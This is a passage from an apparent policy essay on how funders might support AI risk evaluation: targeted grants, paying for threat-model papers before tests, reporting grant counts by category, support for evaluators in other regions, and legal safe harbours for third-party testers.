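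Research on science funding outside AI gives some guidance. Myers found it costly to move biomedical scientists even to a nearby topic, so a funder should pay people who already study hiring to test hiring models rather than try to draw hackers into the subject. Myers also estimated that targeted grants may repay their extra cost because more productive scientists compete for them, which favours a reserved share over a fully open track. But Myers studied an agency with a long record of judging biomedical proposals, and a foundation that knows little about hiring or child development could easily pick the wrong topic.

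Funders could also pay for threat models before they pay for tests. Applicants under Anthropic's national security topic had to do both at once. It would be cheaper to first request short papers that set out who causes the harm, by which steps, and which step a test could detect. Twenty such papers at an illustrative $25,000 each would cost $500,000, less than the largest grant in the AI Safety Fund's biology call. The funder could then pay for tests based on the best one or two.

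Most of the papers would probably lead to nothing, which would be acceptable at this price. A call might also influence people it doesn't fund, as the Swedish calls did. The funder would need to receive ideas about biology and cyberattack in confidence, since a detailed account of an unguarded route to mass harm would help attackers. Publishing ideas about slow or diffuse harms, such as gradual loss of human influence, is much less risky because they don't help anyone carry out an attack.

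The easiest step would be for funders to publish the number of grants they made in each category, which would supply some of the missing values of x. A list would be more useful than the Frontier Model Forum's if it also gave the amount of each grant, a category that two people had agreed on, and the number of applications in each category. Readers could then see whether a category had few grants because few people applied or because reviewers turned applications down.

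Secrecy is a real objection for biology, but not a decisive one. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. A funder could similarly publish the category and size of a biology grant and withhold its subject. Counts also give funders a reason to relabel grants so that their portfolio looks balanced. A funder could put a test of telephone scams under cyberattack or manipulation, and the choice would change the totals but not the work.

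Supporting evaluators from other regions and disciplines takes more than grants. Judging by the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, a team in Lagos would need computing power and access to models to choose which harms it studies. Newcomers also need technical help, and an engineer who spends a month teaching psychologists to run an automated test can't spend that month looking for deception in the next frontier model. Evaluators need less support for harms they can study through a public product.

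Legal protection would make that kind of work safer at little cost to funders. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are rules that protect third-party evaluators who test products in good faith. A university group that tests a chatbot for user dependence or bias would benefit more than METR, which already has agreements with the companies it examines.

Bommasani and colleagues also draw on the early history of the internet to argue that early design choices can fix a technology's path for a long time. They were writing about government policy, but the same could happen in evaluation. Students who learn to write cyber tests today may be reviewing proposals in ten years, and they will know how to recognize a good cyber proposal. The marginal-value formula omits this effect because money is the only thing in it that carries over from one year to the next. A funder who thinks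 a neglected harm will matter later has a reason to support a few people working on it now, somewhat before the formula would justify the first grant.
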